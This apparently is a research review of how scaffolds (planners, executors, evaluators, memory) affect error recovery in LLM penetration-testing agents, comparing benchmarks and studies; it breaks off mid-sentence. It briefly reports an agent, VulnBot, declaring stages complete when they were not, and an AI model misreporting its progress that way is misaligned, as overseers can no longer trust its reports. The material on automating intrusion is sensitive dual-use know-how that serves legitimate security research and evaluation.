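# Scaffold designs and error recovery in AI penetration-testing agents

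## What is a penetration-testing scaffold, and what counts as recovery?

A penetration test is a simulated attack that security specialists mount on a computer system with its owner's permission. They look for weaknesses, exploit some to find out how far a real intruder could get, and report what they find so that the owner can fix it. The work requires experts, who are scarce. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) put the price of one thorough test at $2,500 to $50,000 and add that about 71% of projects have to be finished within a week.

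Since 2023, researchers have been trying to use large language models for penetration testing. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers, 66 of them from 2025 and the first half of 2026. These systems have struggled most with long attacks, and many designers have responded by changing the program around the model rather than the model itself. It is much less clear whether such programs help a system recover from its errors or only help it avoid some of them.

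### The stages of a test

Testers usually start with reconnaissance, in which they find out which machines exist and what anyone can learn about them from outside. They then scan each machine to see which services it runs, such as a web server or a database. In vulnerability assessment they compare these findings with known flaws, and in exploitation they use a flaw to get in. *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts everything after that, including the final report, under post-exploitation. The important parts of this stage for long attacks are privilege escalation, which turns an ordinary account into an administrator's, and lateral movement, which uses access to one machine to reach another.

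In practice the order is looser. Testers survey broadly, dig into a promising spot, and go back to surveying when a new machine gives them a new view of the network. The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, which Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Incalmo*, shows how one step can depend on what an earlier one found. The attackers entered two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one of the servers they found unencrypted passwords, which they used to get into the database servers and copy data from 48 databases. An attacker who overlooked or lost track of those passwords could not have continued by that route.

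Tests also differ in where they begin. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) focuses mainly on the "assumed breach" test, in which the tester starts inside the company network as if someone had already broken in. This kind of test falls between a vulnerability scan, which is broad but often exploits nothing, and a red-team campaign, which pursues one goal in secret.

### The agent loop and the program around it

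A language model on its own only produces text. In the 2023 experiments of Deng and colleagues, a person ran each step that the model suggested and typed the result back in. In an agent, a program does this instead. It sends the model a goal, some rules and the history so far, and the model proposes an action, usually a command for a computer attached to the target network. The program runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input for its next proposal. This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. For example, in the 2025 system of Happe and Cito, the loop stops after ten rounds on one task, and the program stops any command that runs longer than ten minutes, keeping whatever output it has produced.

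The program around the model is the *scaffold*; some researchers call it a harness. It supplies the model's tools, memory, roles and control loop. A *minimal scaffold* gives the model little more than a shell (a window for typing commands), a short prompt and a loop. Elaborate ones add parts:

- A *planner* chooses the next task and an *executor* turns the task into commands.
- A *specialist agent* is a model instance with its own prompt, tools or documents for one kind of task.
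- A *high-level action* is a single instruction, such as "scan this network", that ordinary code expands into many low-level commands.
- An external memory can hold the *attack state*: the hosts, services and credentials found so far, the access gained, and the attempts that failed.
- A search procedure can support *backtracking*, which means leaving a failing line of attack and returning to an earlier choice.

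Scaffolds vary considerably in size. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) count 630 lines of code in their own scaffold, which is deliberately small but still has a planner and an executor, compared with 4,902 in the core of Incalmo and 9,100 in the core of CAI.

Evaluators care about this because a test can only measure a model inside some scaffold. In tests by Singer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one valuable target in 37 of 40 practice networks with their own scaffold and in 3 of 40 with a shell and an expert-written prompt.

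A comparison like that shows that the scaffold mattered, but not which part of it made the difference. Happe and Cito complain in their 2026 paper that published systems often bundle architecture, prompts and tools together, so nobody can tell what each one adds to a simple agent. The usual remedy is an *ablation*, a test that removes or adds one component to measure its effect. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with plain shell access and then add better tools, a search method and a memory, in that order. They therefore measure the effect of memory on top of the other two additions, and its effect on its own could be larger or smaller.

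### Why long attacks strain the loop

The loop works well enough when each command either succeeds or fails with a clear message, but errors from penetration-testing tools are often unclear or misleading. In the 2025 study by Happe and Cito, 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid, though the model writing them, GPT-4o, is now old. Some commands had a missing or wrong parameter, and the tool rejected them at once with an error message that the model could use to correct itself. Others had a parameter that the tool accepted although it made no sense, such as two machine names run together as one. These failed later, often with what looked like a network fault. Many security tools also print a connection error when the real problem is a wrong password, and an agent that trusts the message will then investigate the network.

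The agent also has incomplete information, since it knows only what its commands have revealed. When an attempt fails, the command may have been wrong, the machine may not have the flaw, a firewall may have blocked the attempt, or the exploit may work only some of the time. Trying again to find out can cause further problems, because a failed exploit can crash its target and a few wrong passwords can lock an account.

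The context window also limits how much text the model can take in at once. In one run that Singer and colleagues examined, 108 commands left 54,000 tokens (word fragments) in the context, and a single command had added over 30,000 characters of file paths. Models use a crowded context less well. Deng and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that accuracy in a controlled test fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. The 2023 study had already found that models focus on the latest task and overlook earlier discoveries.

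The contents of the context window probably matter too. *MazeRunner* (2026) describes a "depth-first trap", in which failed attempts at one task pile up in the context and the model fixates on that task, inventing redundant work. The paper bases this on patterns in its logs and offers the mechanism as an intuition, so it is plausible but not measured. If it is right, a record of failures may help an agent avoid repeating them, but may also keep it stuck on the same task if the record grows too long.

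All of these difficulties get worse because later steps depend on earlier ones. Singer and colleagues point out that a botched exploit keeps the agent from reaching both that machine and every weakness behind it. Forgetting has the same effect. Deng and colleagues (2026) classified 18% of 200 failed runs as "context forgetting", where, for example, the agent had lost a credential from the reconnaissance stage by the time it needed it.

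### A login that fails

Suppose an agent finds a user name and password in a file on one server and tries them on another, and the login fails.

The agent may have mistyped the name. That would be an *execution error*, in which the step is sound but the agent carries it out badly, through wrong syntax, wrong parameters or a misread output. The agent can correct the spelling without changing its plan. If it then gets in, that is *recovery*, which here means reaching the goal of a step, or a useful alternative to it, after a failed attempt.

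After a failed login, an agent may try the same name and password through a different login program. This looks like a new approach in the log because the command is new. But if the server has no such account, the second attempt will fail too, because it also assumes that the credential works there. Switching programs helps only if the program was at fault. This does happen. The agent in Happe and Cito's 2025 study often turned to a second password-cracking tool when it could not format its input correctly for the first. So checking whether the command changed is not enough to tell a repair from a repeat.

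The agent could also check whether the credential is valid on that server. The account might exist only on the machine where the file was, or in another part of the company's network, or the password might be out of date. Checking where the account belongs or looking for a different credential is a *meaningful adaptation*, which means changing the failed assumption or strategy rather than rewording the same attempt.

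An agent can recover without meaningfully adapting, as when it fixes a typing mistake, or adapt without recovering, as when it rightly gives up on the credential but finds no other way in. A study that counts only successful attacks will miss the second case. Counting changes of course instead will miss the first, and may give credit for pointless changes. Classifying either case properly requires working out why the attempt failed, which may not be clear from the log.

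Recovery also depends on noticing the failure, which agents do unreliably. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) reports from the logs of an agent system called VulnBot that it sometimes declared a stage complete when it had only worked out how to do it. At other times it already had access to the machine but judged the attempt a failure and took a detour that roughly doubled the number of rounds. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes an older agent that misread an output and then ran a password-guessing loop for about ten cycles. The paper attributes the final failure to both the misreading and not finding the right path, and rules out lost context.

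This kind of repetition can also occur in planning. Happe and Cito call it a "rabbit hole" when the planner keeps issuing the same task, for example more than five times in a row. They found at least one rabbit hole in each of their six runs in 2025. Professional testers report doing this too.

### Four practice environments

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from four sets of practice targets, which differ greatly in how long an attack must be.

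| Environment | Machines | Length of an attack | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW benchmark | 104 separate web challenges | Usually 1–3 steps | Solve a web security challenge |
| PentestGPT benchmark | 13 targets, one machine each | 9–22 subtasks per machine | Full control of the machine |
| GOAD | One network of 5 Windows servers | 5–10 chained steps | Control of servers and accounts |
| MHBench | 40 networks of 22–50 hosts | 5–104 tasks per network | Key data, or control of key hosts |

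The lengths are only roughly comparable because each group of researchers divides attacks differently. The count is uncertain even within MHBench. Singer and colleagues give 104 tasks as the maximum in their main text, but 246 in an appendix for collecting all the data in their replica of the Equifax network.

XBOW mostly tests whether an agent can use its tools, because an attack that takes two steps leaves little room to forget a discovery or follow a bad plan for hours. The 13 machines in the PentestGPT benchmark test more than that, since the agent has to get from reconnaissance to full control. They come from Hack The Box and VulnHub, two platforms where people practise hacking legally. In 2023, Deng and colleagues divided the machines into 182 subtasks to give credit for partial progress, and had three certified testers check the solutions. The machines are retired and have public walkthroughs.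 Models may have been trained on these, which could inflate the scores.

GOAD (Game of Active Directory) imitates a company network that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines. OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, lists it as having three domains (groups of machines and accounts under common administration) in two forests (groups of domains). Simulated users are active in the background. GOAD is the most realistic of the three environments that Deng and colleagues used in 2026, but it was not designed to be hard to attack. In its documentation, Orange Cyberdefense describes GOAD as a place to practise many common attacks and warns that its many flaws make it too easy for anyone who treats it as a challenge.

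MHBench is the largest of the four. Singer and colleagues designed ten of its networks by hand, basing them partly on real breaches, and generated the other thirty by algorithm. Their headline measure of success is generous, since an agent needs to get only one valuable target in at least one of five attempts.

The environments also differ in the kinds of recovery they allow. GOAD has many routes to the same goal, so an agent that abandons one can often succeed by another. In most of the MHBench networks for which Singer and colleagues wrote out a solution, only one path leads to the goal. An agent there can back out of a dead end, but it must eventually make the steps on that path work, so these networks are a weaker test of a scaffold's ability to find alternatives.

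None of the four has an active defender in its standard form. Some GOAD servers run Windows' built-in antivirus program, but no person or agent watches for the intruder and responds. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) first ran eight scenarios without defenders, then added defenders to two MHBench scenarios. In the standard tests, an agent can fail at the same login ten times with little consequence beyond lost time, used context space and perhaps a locked account. On a defended network, the second or third failure might end the attack, so recovery rates from these environments are likely to overstate how well agents that rely on persistence would recover there.

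## How can better recovery be told apart from fewer mistakes?

A scaffold can raise an agent's success rate by making each attempt more likely to work or by helping the agent recover when an attempt fails. Either way, the agent takes over more machines, so a study would have to record more than the final count to show which happened.

### Two probabilities

Suppose that an attack consists of *n* steps and that all of them have to succeed. The agent's first attempt at a step works with probability *p*. When it fails, the agent recovers with probability *r*. The step then succeeds overall with probability

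*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

and if the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ.

An agent with *p* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.20 gets through 76% of steps (*s* = 0.76), but it gets through ten in a row only 6% of the time. If a new scaffold supplies better tools that raise *p* to 0.95 while *r* stays the same, *s* rises to 0.96 and the ten-step attack succeeds 66% of the time. A scaffold that leaves *p* at 0.70 and raises *r* to just under 0.87 produces the same *s* and the same success rate. Someone who sees only that success rose from 6% to 66% cannot tell which scaffold the agent had.

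The logs would differ, though. In a successful ten-step run, the agent with better recovery would have repaired 2.7 failed steps on average, and the agent with better tools only 0.1. So a study can separate the two if it records whether the first attempt at each step worked and whether the agent eventually completed the step.

At the starting values, raising *p* helps more than raising *r*. One more percentage point of *p* adds 0.8 points to *s*, while one more point of *r* adds only 0.3, because recovery matters only for the 30% of steps that fail. Recovery still matters when errors are rare. With *p* already at 0.95, raising *r* from 0.20 to 0.87 increases the chance of completing a 50-step attack from 13% to 72%.

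### What the model leaves out

In a real penetration test, later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that has lost a password from an early step will almost certainly fail a later login that needs it, however well it handles logins in general.

The formula also assumes a single chain of steps, but on GOAD an agent can fail permanently at one step and still reach the goal by another route. Counting a useful alternative route as recovery would account for this, though *r* would then depend on the network as well as the agent.

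Some failures, such as a crashed service or a locked account, may prevent a second attempt, so *r* depends on how the first attempt failed.

*r* also depends on how many retries the scaffold allows. If each retry independently has a 30% chance of working, one retry gives *r* = 0.30 and five give *r* = 0.83. A scaffold that allows more rounds could therefore seem to improve recovery even if the agent is no better at working out what went wrong.

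The results also depend on what counts as a step. In the system that Deng and colleagues built in 2026, some tools come bundled with code that tries an alternative when the preferred tool fails. An evaluator who treats the bundle as one step will record a high *p*, while one who counts each command will record a failure and a recovery. Either choice is defensible, but a comparison of two scaffolds has to use the same one for both.

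### What the usual measures reveal

Final success is the most common measure. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier systems whose designers all evaluated them by final outcome. This measure estimates only *s*ⁿ.

Taking the best of several runs makes it even harder to tell better recovery from fewer mistakes. An agent that succeeds about 6% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent runs about 28% of the time, with no change in *p* or *r*. Each restart gets the agent out of any dead end it had reached, so the evaluators are in effect doing some of the recovery. The best-of-five measure that Singer and colleagues use for MHBench has this problem, as does the best-of-three measure that Deng and colleagues use for some of their results.

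#### Milestones

Milestones give credit for partial progress. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) includes 33 vulnerable systems, of which 22 resemble course exercises and 11 contain publicly known flaws. Each system has a list of intermediate results that an agent has to reach, such as finding the target or logging in. A language model reads the agent's log and marks the milestones reached, and a person can correct the marks.

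The autonomous agent, running on GPT-4o, solved one of the 11 realistic tasks. Its success rates at each stage show where it failed on the other ten. It found all 11 targets, identified the vulnerable application on six, picked a suitable exploit for five, got the exploit to work on two and captured the flag (hidden text that proves success) on one.

This is much more informative than "1 out of 11", but each rate is still a value of *s*. An agent that sets up an exploit correctly on the first try reaches the same milestone as one that needs six attempts. In the log of one successful run, the agent's first login fails and its next command goes to the wrong machine, but neither event appears among the milestones.

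The number of steps before each milestone helps a little in telling the two apart. On an easy task, the agent succeeded in all ten repeated runs but took from 2 to 14 steps to get into the machine. In the slow runs, it may have failed and recovered, or just done unnecessary work.

Gioacchini and colleagues also tested an agent that received one sub-task at a time from a person, and success across the 33 tasks rose from 21% to 64%. The person could point out a mistake and tell the agent to correct it. The program also emptied the agent's working memory between sub-tasks. So the gain could have come from better planning, a less crowded context, or a human noticing the failures.

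#### Stage scores

PentestEval comes closer to separating *p* from *r*. Yang and colleagues divided attacks on 12 web systems into stages and tested nine models, all now old. At each stage they gave the model an expert's answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake could not lower a later score.

Their score for writing an exploit is close to *p* because it covers only the first version. On average, 69% of the exploits ran without a syntax error and 26% achieved their purpose. These averages are rough, because one model's command-line exploits score 0.01 for syntax and 0.95 for achieving their purpose. The paper defines both scores as shares of all attempts, so the second should not be higher than the first.

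A separate revision stage measures a narrow kind of *r*. The models received 36 exploits with syntax errors, along with the error messages, and had up to five tries at fixing each. They fixed about 60% (the paper gives both 0.60 and 0.62). Putting this into the formula with the 69% gives an *s* of about 0.88 for producing an exploit that runs. But the revision stage checks only whether an exploit runs, so one that does nothing useful still counts as repaired. A model could therefore score high here and still recover very poorly in an actual attack.

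Yang and colleagues then replaced parts of a simple pipeline's output with expert answers. The pipeline ran the stages in a fixed order, had no fallback mechanism, and succeeded in 31% of runs. Success rose to 50% with an expert's list of weaknesses, to 53% when experts also removed the weaknesses that did not apply, and to 67% when they also set the priorities for the attack. The pipeline's ability to recover had not improved, so better choices alone can produce a gain as large as many that designers report for new scaffolds.

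One of the 12 scenarios shows the difference between avoiding an error and recovering from it. Every system received the same server response, which revealed a hidden page. The pipeline added the page to its list of weaknesses straight away and so avoided a detour. PentestGPT had to recover from one, turning to the page only after other attempts had failed. Another system, PentestAgent, never turned to it.

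#### Judged scores

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade entire runs on 50 hacking puzzles. Their program, CTFJudge, summarises a run, compares it with an expert's written solution and gives six scores. Two of these, technical accuracy (carrying out commands correctly) and adaptability (handling the unexpected), closely resemble *p* and *r*.

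Failed runs scored far below successful ones on adaptability, efficiency and exploitation method, but about the same on reconnaissance and understanding the flaw. This does not establish that poor adaptability caused the failures, because the grading model sees how each run ended, which may influence its scores. A run in which nothing goes wrong also gets an adaptability score, although it contains no evidence of how the agent adapts. The scores do capture something other than success, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash while solving 24 puzzles to Flash's 32. Shao and colleagues attribute this to Pro's more systematic approach. A later section covers a different judged study that looks specifically at adaptation after failure.

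#### Retries and backtracks

Counts of retries and backtracks depend on *p* as well as on recovery, because an agent that seldom fails has little to retry. A low count can also mean that the agent gives up early. In PentestEval, Claude 3.7 needed the fewest rounds to fix a broken script, 1.5 on average, but that average covers only the 31% of broken scripts that it fixed, the smallest share of any model.

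A moderate amount of backtracking worked best when Deng and colleagues tuned their search-based agent on a separate set of machines. The agent completed 73.8% of subtasks with settings that produced a backtrack rate of 34%, compared with 68.4% at a rate of 12% and 69.8% at 51%. A count of backtracks measures recovery only if evaluators also record how many failures there were and how many of the changes of course helped.

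### Two hundred failed runs

Another approach is to read the logs and classify what went wrong. Deng and colleagues did this for 200 unsuccessful runs, 40 from each of five systems. Two researchers coded the runs independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

"Type A" failures, or capability gaps, made up 42% of all failures. In these runs, the agent describes a correct approach but cannot carry it out, for example because it lacks a tool or gets the syntax wrong. The other 58% were "Type B", or complexity barriers. In these runs, the agent has already shown that it can use its tools, but it does not work out how to complete the task.

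The mix of failure types changes with the length of the task. Type A made up 68% of failures on XBOW, where attacks are short, and Type B made up 79% on GOAD, where they are longer. If each step carried a fixed risk of each type, longer tasks would fail more often but the mix would stay the same. The shift therefore suggests that Type B failures build up over a run in a way that a fixed risk per step doesn't capture. However, GOAD and XBOW also differ in the kind of target, which weakens this evidence.

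The split between Type A and Type B does not separate low *p* from low *r*, although Type A resembles the first and Type B the second. In the model, a run fails only if an attempt fails and the agent does not recover. Each of the 200 failed runs, including those that ended in bad syntax, therefore contains both an error and a failure to recover from it. The agents may have made and fixed just as many syntax errors in their successful runs, which the researchers did not code. The percentages describe only the errors that ended runs, which may be quite different from the errors agents make overall.

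The subcategories do not line up with *p* and *r* either.

| Type | What went wrong | Share of failed runs | In terms of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% | Low *p*, then no repair or substitute |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | Low *p*; misreading can also hide a failure, which lowers *r* |
| B | Context forgetting | 18% | Memory failure that lowers *p* at a later step |
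| B | Premature commitment | 16% | Mainly low *r* |
| B | Too much or too little exploration | 12% | Poor choice of when to move on; perhaps no failed step at all |
| B | Broken chain between stages | 12% | Steps succeed separately but lose information between them |

Premature commitment is the clearest recovery failure. The agent goes deep into one line of attack without enough reconnaissance and misses easier ones. Its first choice may have been an error, but the run fails because the agent stays with it. Forgetting a credential, by contrast, is a memory failure. The agent may be able to change course after a failed login and still have no password to log in with. A scaffold with better memory would reduce Type B failures without making the agent any better at recovery.

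Only premature commitment, at 16%, fits well as a failure of recovery, though parts of several other rows might also count. The 58% is therefore not the share of failures due to poor recovery.

Deng and colleagues describe Type A failures as those that better tooling can fix. They tested this by giving PentestGPT extra tool documentation, which raised its XBOW score from 27% to 38%. This removed only about 15% of its failures, far fewer than the 68% expected from the coding. The two figures do not contradict each other, because documentation is only one part of tooling. The paper's introduction states that estimating task difficulty cut the Type B rate from 58% to 27% and left Type A unchanged. This would be the best evidence that the two types are separate problems, but the paper describes no experiment behind it.

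### Counting errors and repairs separately

Outside penetration testing, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured errors and recoveries separately. In *When to Intervene?*, they collected 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. This process identified 1,403 errors, of which the agents fixed 725 without help, for an overall *r* of about 0.52.

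Three of the models worked on largely the same desktop tasks:

| Model | Errors per run | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 61% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than its predecessor and recovered from a larger share of them. Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors than Sonnet 4.5 but recovered from a smaller share. A success rate alone would not show this difference. The figures are per run, not per step, so they also depend on the length of each model's runs.

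Duan and colleagues also give reason to doubt that *r* is constant. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of errors of a different type. They may have learned something during the run, or some types of error may be easy to fix every time. Agents completed 60% of the runs in which they fixed every error, but only 18% of those in which they fixed some and 21% of those in which they fixed none. This is roughly what one would expect if a single unfixed error is enough to make a task fail.

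A more controlled method is *fault injection*, in which the evaluator makes a tool fail at a chosen moment and watches what the agent does. This takes *p* out of the comparison, because every agent faces a failure whether or not it would have caused one itself. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), for example, compares recovery methods on the same tasks with the same schedule of faults.

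In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected tool faults to measure the parts of recovery separately. In 1,920 trials with six models, a tool might time out, disappear, reject a renamed parameter, or return a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error message and in 59% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials with no injected fault, so the 59% overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. Models with an extended reasoning phase noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts but changed their plans more often, so their overall recovery was about the same.

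Such a test also needs a baseline, because two fault-free runs of the same task in the trials ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Without the fault-free runs, Kraishan might have blamed the faults for differences that arose by chance. Compared with this baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 40%.

Holding the failure fixed also lets researchers test a recovery aid by itself. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared advice on how to recover from injected tool errors with a neutral reminder. In the main comparisons, the advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points, but the last two results are inconclusive because some runs were missing. In a later test on six related tasks, a revised version of the advice produced 161 correct results in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. A component meant to aid recovery may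 therefore have no effect or even do harm.

None of these studies involved penetration testing, where fault injection would be harder to interpret. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two agents can face the same fault and reach the same outcome after seeing different evidence. Perhaps only one of them saw information that contradicted the false result. In a penetration test, almost everything an agent knows about the network comes from its own earlier commands, so two agents that face the same failed login may have very different chances of finding out why it failed.

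## Does separating planning from execution help agents recover?

A model in a simple loop has to keep track of the whole attack while getting each command right. Many designers split these two jobs between a planner and an executor. A planner that does not see every failed command may abandon a hopeless task more readily, which would improve recovery. But the split may also prevent some failures from happening at all, because the planner chooses better tasks or the executor has a less crowded context.

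### PentestGPT and its task tree

The best-known early system to separate planning from execution is the original PentestGPT, which Deng and colleagues designed in 2023 and published in 2024. Deng's group built a different, search-based system in 2026. Before building PentestGPT, they tried plain chatbots on their 13 practice machines and sorted the causes of 195 failed trials. The most common cause was lost context (74 cases), followed by wrong or invented commands (55) and deadlocks (45).

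PentestGPT has three modules, each a separate conversation with the model. The reasoning module is the planner, meant to prevent lost context and fixation on the latest task. It keeps a "pentesting task tree", an indented plain-text list of tasks marked as finished, failed or still to do. The model updates the tree after each result, and a check confirms that only entries without subtasks have changed, because an error by the model could otherwise alter the whole history. The module then collects the open tasks, estimates which is most promising and passes it on.

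The generation module is the executor. It starts a fresh conversation for each task and expands the task into detailed steps before writing any commands. This should reduce the number of wrong or invented commands. The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages and source code so that they don't fill the context.

The people who ran the commands in the tests had to follow each suggestion exactly, even if they could see it was wrong, except that they could adapt commands meant for an older version of a tool. An agent working alone would have had to recover from the errors in those outdated commands itself.

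The tree makes recovery easier because it keeps failed tasks beside the ones still to do. But the planning model decides each time whether another branch looks better, and nothing forces it to move on.

With GPT-4, PentestGPT completed 138 of the 182 subtasks, compared with 87 for GPT-4 alone, a gain of 59%. (Another table in the paper lists 95 for GPT-4 alone, which would make the gain 45%.) The 228.6% gain over GPT-3.5 reported in the abstract compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 alone. When both used GPT-3.5, PentestGPT completed only 50 subtasks, compared with 42 for the model alone.

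Deng and colleagues then removed one module at a time:

| Version, all on GPT-4 | Subtasks completed (of 182) | Machines fully compromised (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PentestGPT | 138 | 8 |
| Without parsing | 115 | 6 |
| Without generation | 100 | 5 |
| Without reasoning | 74 | 4 |
| GPT-4 alone | 87 | 5 |

PentestGPT's reasoning module mattered most. Without it, the system did worse than GPT-4 alone, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the generation module's lengthy output obscuring the context. This suggests that an elaborate executor can hurt performance when it has no planner. But removing the reasoning module also removes the task tree, so the module's benefit may have come from that written record rather than from a separate planner.

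Subtask counts can't show whether an agent made fewer errors or recovered from them better, but the paper's main example of better strategy seems to show an agent avoiding an error. On one machine, the attack had to combine a weakness in a file-transfer service with the web server. GPT-4 alone found the weakness but never connected it with the web server. PentestGPT looked at both services before committing to either and found that they gave access to the same files, so it had no failed approach to recover from.

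The original design also seems to have depended on its human operator. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran it with minimal human help on a different set of targets in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*. Its performance dropped sharply after the first milestone, finding the machines and their services. By August 2026, Deng and colleagues' open-source PentestGPT ran without a human operator and relied on a general-purpose coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, to do the work.

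### Three designs on one model

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, ran a more controlled comparison. They chose 30 web challenges from the XBOW benchmark (10 easy, 16 medium and 4 hard) and solved them all by hand so they could tell where an agent went wrong. They then built three agents on GPT-5 with the same tools. Each agent attempted every challenge three times, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt.

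The simplest agent has only an executor. Another adds an evaluator, a model instance that reads the executor's stated reason for each action before the action runs. If the reason scores poorly, the evaluator blocks the action and sends back advice. It can block each action up to three times, after which the action runs anyway.

The most elaborate agent also has a planner. A reconnaissance component explores the website, the planner identifies the likely vulnerability and writes a plan, and both the executor and the evaluator receive it. The paper describes a pipeline without repeated replanning, so the planner runs at the start and does not respond to later failures.

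| | Executor | Executor and evaluator | Planner, executor and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved at least once (of 30) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Challenges solved in all three runs | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Successful runs (of 90) | 45 | 50 | 53 |
| Average steps per run | 31.6 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
| Average cost | $0.90 | $0.64 | $0.59 |
| Average time | 337 s | 799 s | 926 s |

On a best-of-three measure, the designs and Claude Code each solved 19 challenges, but the designs differed in reliability. On the 19 challenges it could solve, the executor alone succeeded in 79% of runs, compared with 88% for the agent with an evaluator and 93% for the agent with both additions.

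I wouldn't put much weight on the last step of that increase.

 The planner added three successful runs in 90, which could easily be chance. Bouchari and colleagues also never tested a planner without an evaluator.

#### The evaluator

Of the two probabilities, the evaluator should mainly raise *p*. It acts before a command runs, so a bad action it blocks never becomes a failed attempt. It could also improve recovery by blocking a repeat of an action that just failed. But it judges each action without the full record of the run, so it will often miss repeats.

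Without a planner, there were 5 rejections per 100 executor steps on easy challenges, 15 on medium ones and 18 on hard ones. With a planner, the rates were 11, 15 and 13. Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the planner deals with some of the difficulty that would otherwise lead to rejections.

They also suspect that, without a plan, the executor and evaluator get into loops when a run is going badly. On medium challenges, unsolved runs averaged seven rejections and solved runs averaged three, but the unsolved runs were also twice as long. Their rejection rate per step was 16%, compared with 14% for solved runs, and on easy challenges the unsolved runs had the lower rate. The counts are weak evidence of loops and, like counts of backtracks, they don't show how often the change helped.

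Other studies of checking components have similar gaps. *APT-Agent* (2026) comes closest to counting errors and repairs separately. Its agent made 53 calls to modules from Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, and hallucinated 16 of them. A "rectification" component corrected 10 of the 16. For this one kind of error, *p* is therefore about 0.70 and *r* about 0.63. Removing the component reduced successful runs from 59 to 50 out of 70.

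*MazeRunner* makes a stronger claim for its reviewer, a component that corrects the agent's course. Performance fell most when the researchers removed it, and the paper concludes that the system cannot recover from failures without it. But they ran this ablation on only five targets, all chosen because the full system had already broken into them, so removing a component was more likely to lower performance than to raise it.

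#### The planner

The planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges. None of the agents, including Claude Code, recognised the vulnerability in the other seven. Of the 23, the executor and evaluator failed to exploit four. Three of these were cross-site scripting challenges, in which the attacker's code has to run in a web browser. The agents had no browser, so better planning or recovery would not have helped with those three.

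Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the vulnerability is the main bottleneck. This is plausible for short web challenges. But the executor alone also solved 19 challenges, so it could find most of these vulnerabilities without a planner, though less reliably.

Successful runs took about 11 steps in all three designs. The failed runs differed more. The executor alone often continued until it reached the limit, while the agent with a planner gave up after about 40 steps on average. Much of the saving in steps and cost therefore comes from having fewer failed runs and ending them sooner. (The figure of 11 is probably a median. If it were the mean, the executor's failed runs would have to average 52 steps, which is over the limit.)

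Stopping early saves money when the plan is wrong, but the agent hasn't recovered. It has noticed that its approach isn't working, but the planner does not supply another.

Two logs of the executor running without a planner suggest that a plan prevents an agent from wandering away from a good line of attack. In one, the agent confirmed a usable flaw at step 9, then spent six steps on unrelated guesses before returning to it. In the other, it found a way past a website's filter by step 31, abandoned it, and searched image files for the flag until the run ended. Neither detour began with a failed attempt, and in both runs the agent needed to persist with what it had found. An agent in a dead end needs to change its approach, and a plan that nobody revises might make that harder.

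*Pen-Strategist* (2026) also found that better planning reduced mistakes. Adding a model for choosing strategies to an existing agent cut wrong strategy choices from four to two and raised subtask completion by 21.8%. A second model, which predicts the next step, then eliminated the tool-related errors and raised completion by a further 11.5%. Although the error counts are tiny, they show that the strategy model improved the choice of task and the step model improved its execution. Neither result measures what the agent did after a failure. He and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that explicit planning structure reduces hallucinated actions and improves task completion, which is mostly a claim about *p*.

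### Revising the plan

A planner can contribute more to recovery if it receives the result of each task. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for solving hacking puzzles in which a planner delegates one task at a time. Each executor starts with an empty conversation and returns a summary when it finishes or gets stuck. The planner then revises the plan and delegates the next task. The planner can run commands to explore, but it has no tools for writing files or taking programs apart, which discourages it from trying to solve the puzzle itself.

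This arrangement keeps failed commands out of the planner's context, but it can also hide the reason for a failure. If an executor mistypes a user name and reports only that the login failed, the planner may discard a valid credential. If the executor returns no summary, the planner gets only a warning. The arrangement therefore depends on executors fixing their own execution errors and accurately reporting those they can't fix.

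#### A symbolic planner

Wang and colleagues replaced the language-model planner with classical planning, an older branch of AI. A classical planner works with a list of facts and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, facts that hold afterwards. For example, finding a particular web application is an effect of a scan and a precondition for the tools that test that application.

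Ordinary classical planning assumes that the planner knows all the relevant facts and can predict what each action will do. Neither is true in a penetration test. The system that Wang and colleagues built, CheckMate, therefore leaves some effects open until the action has run:

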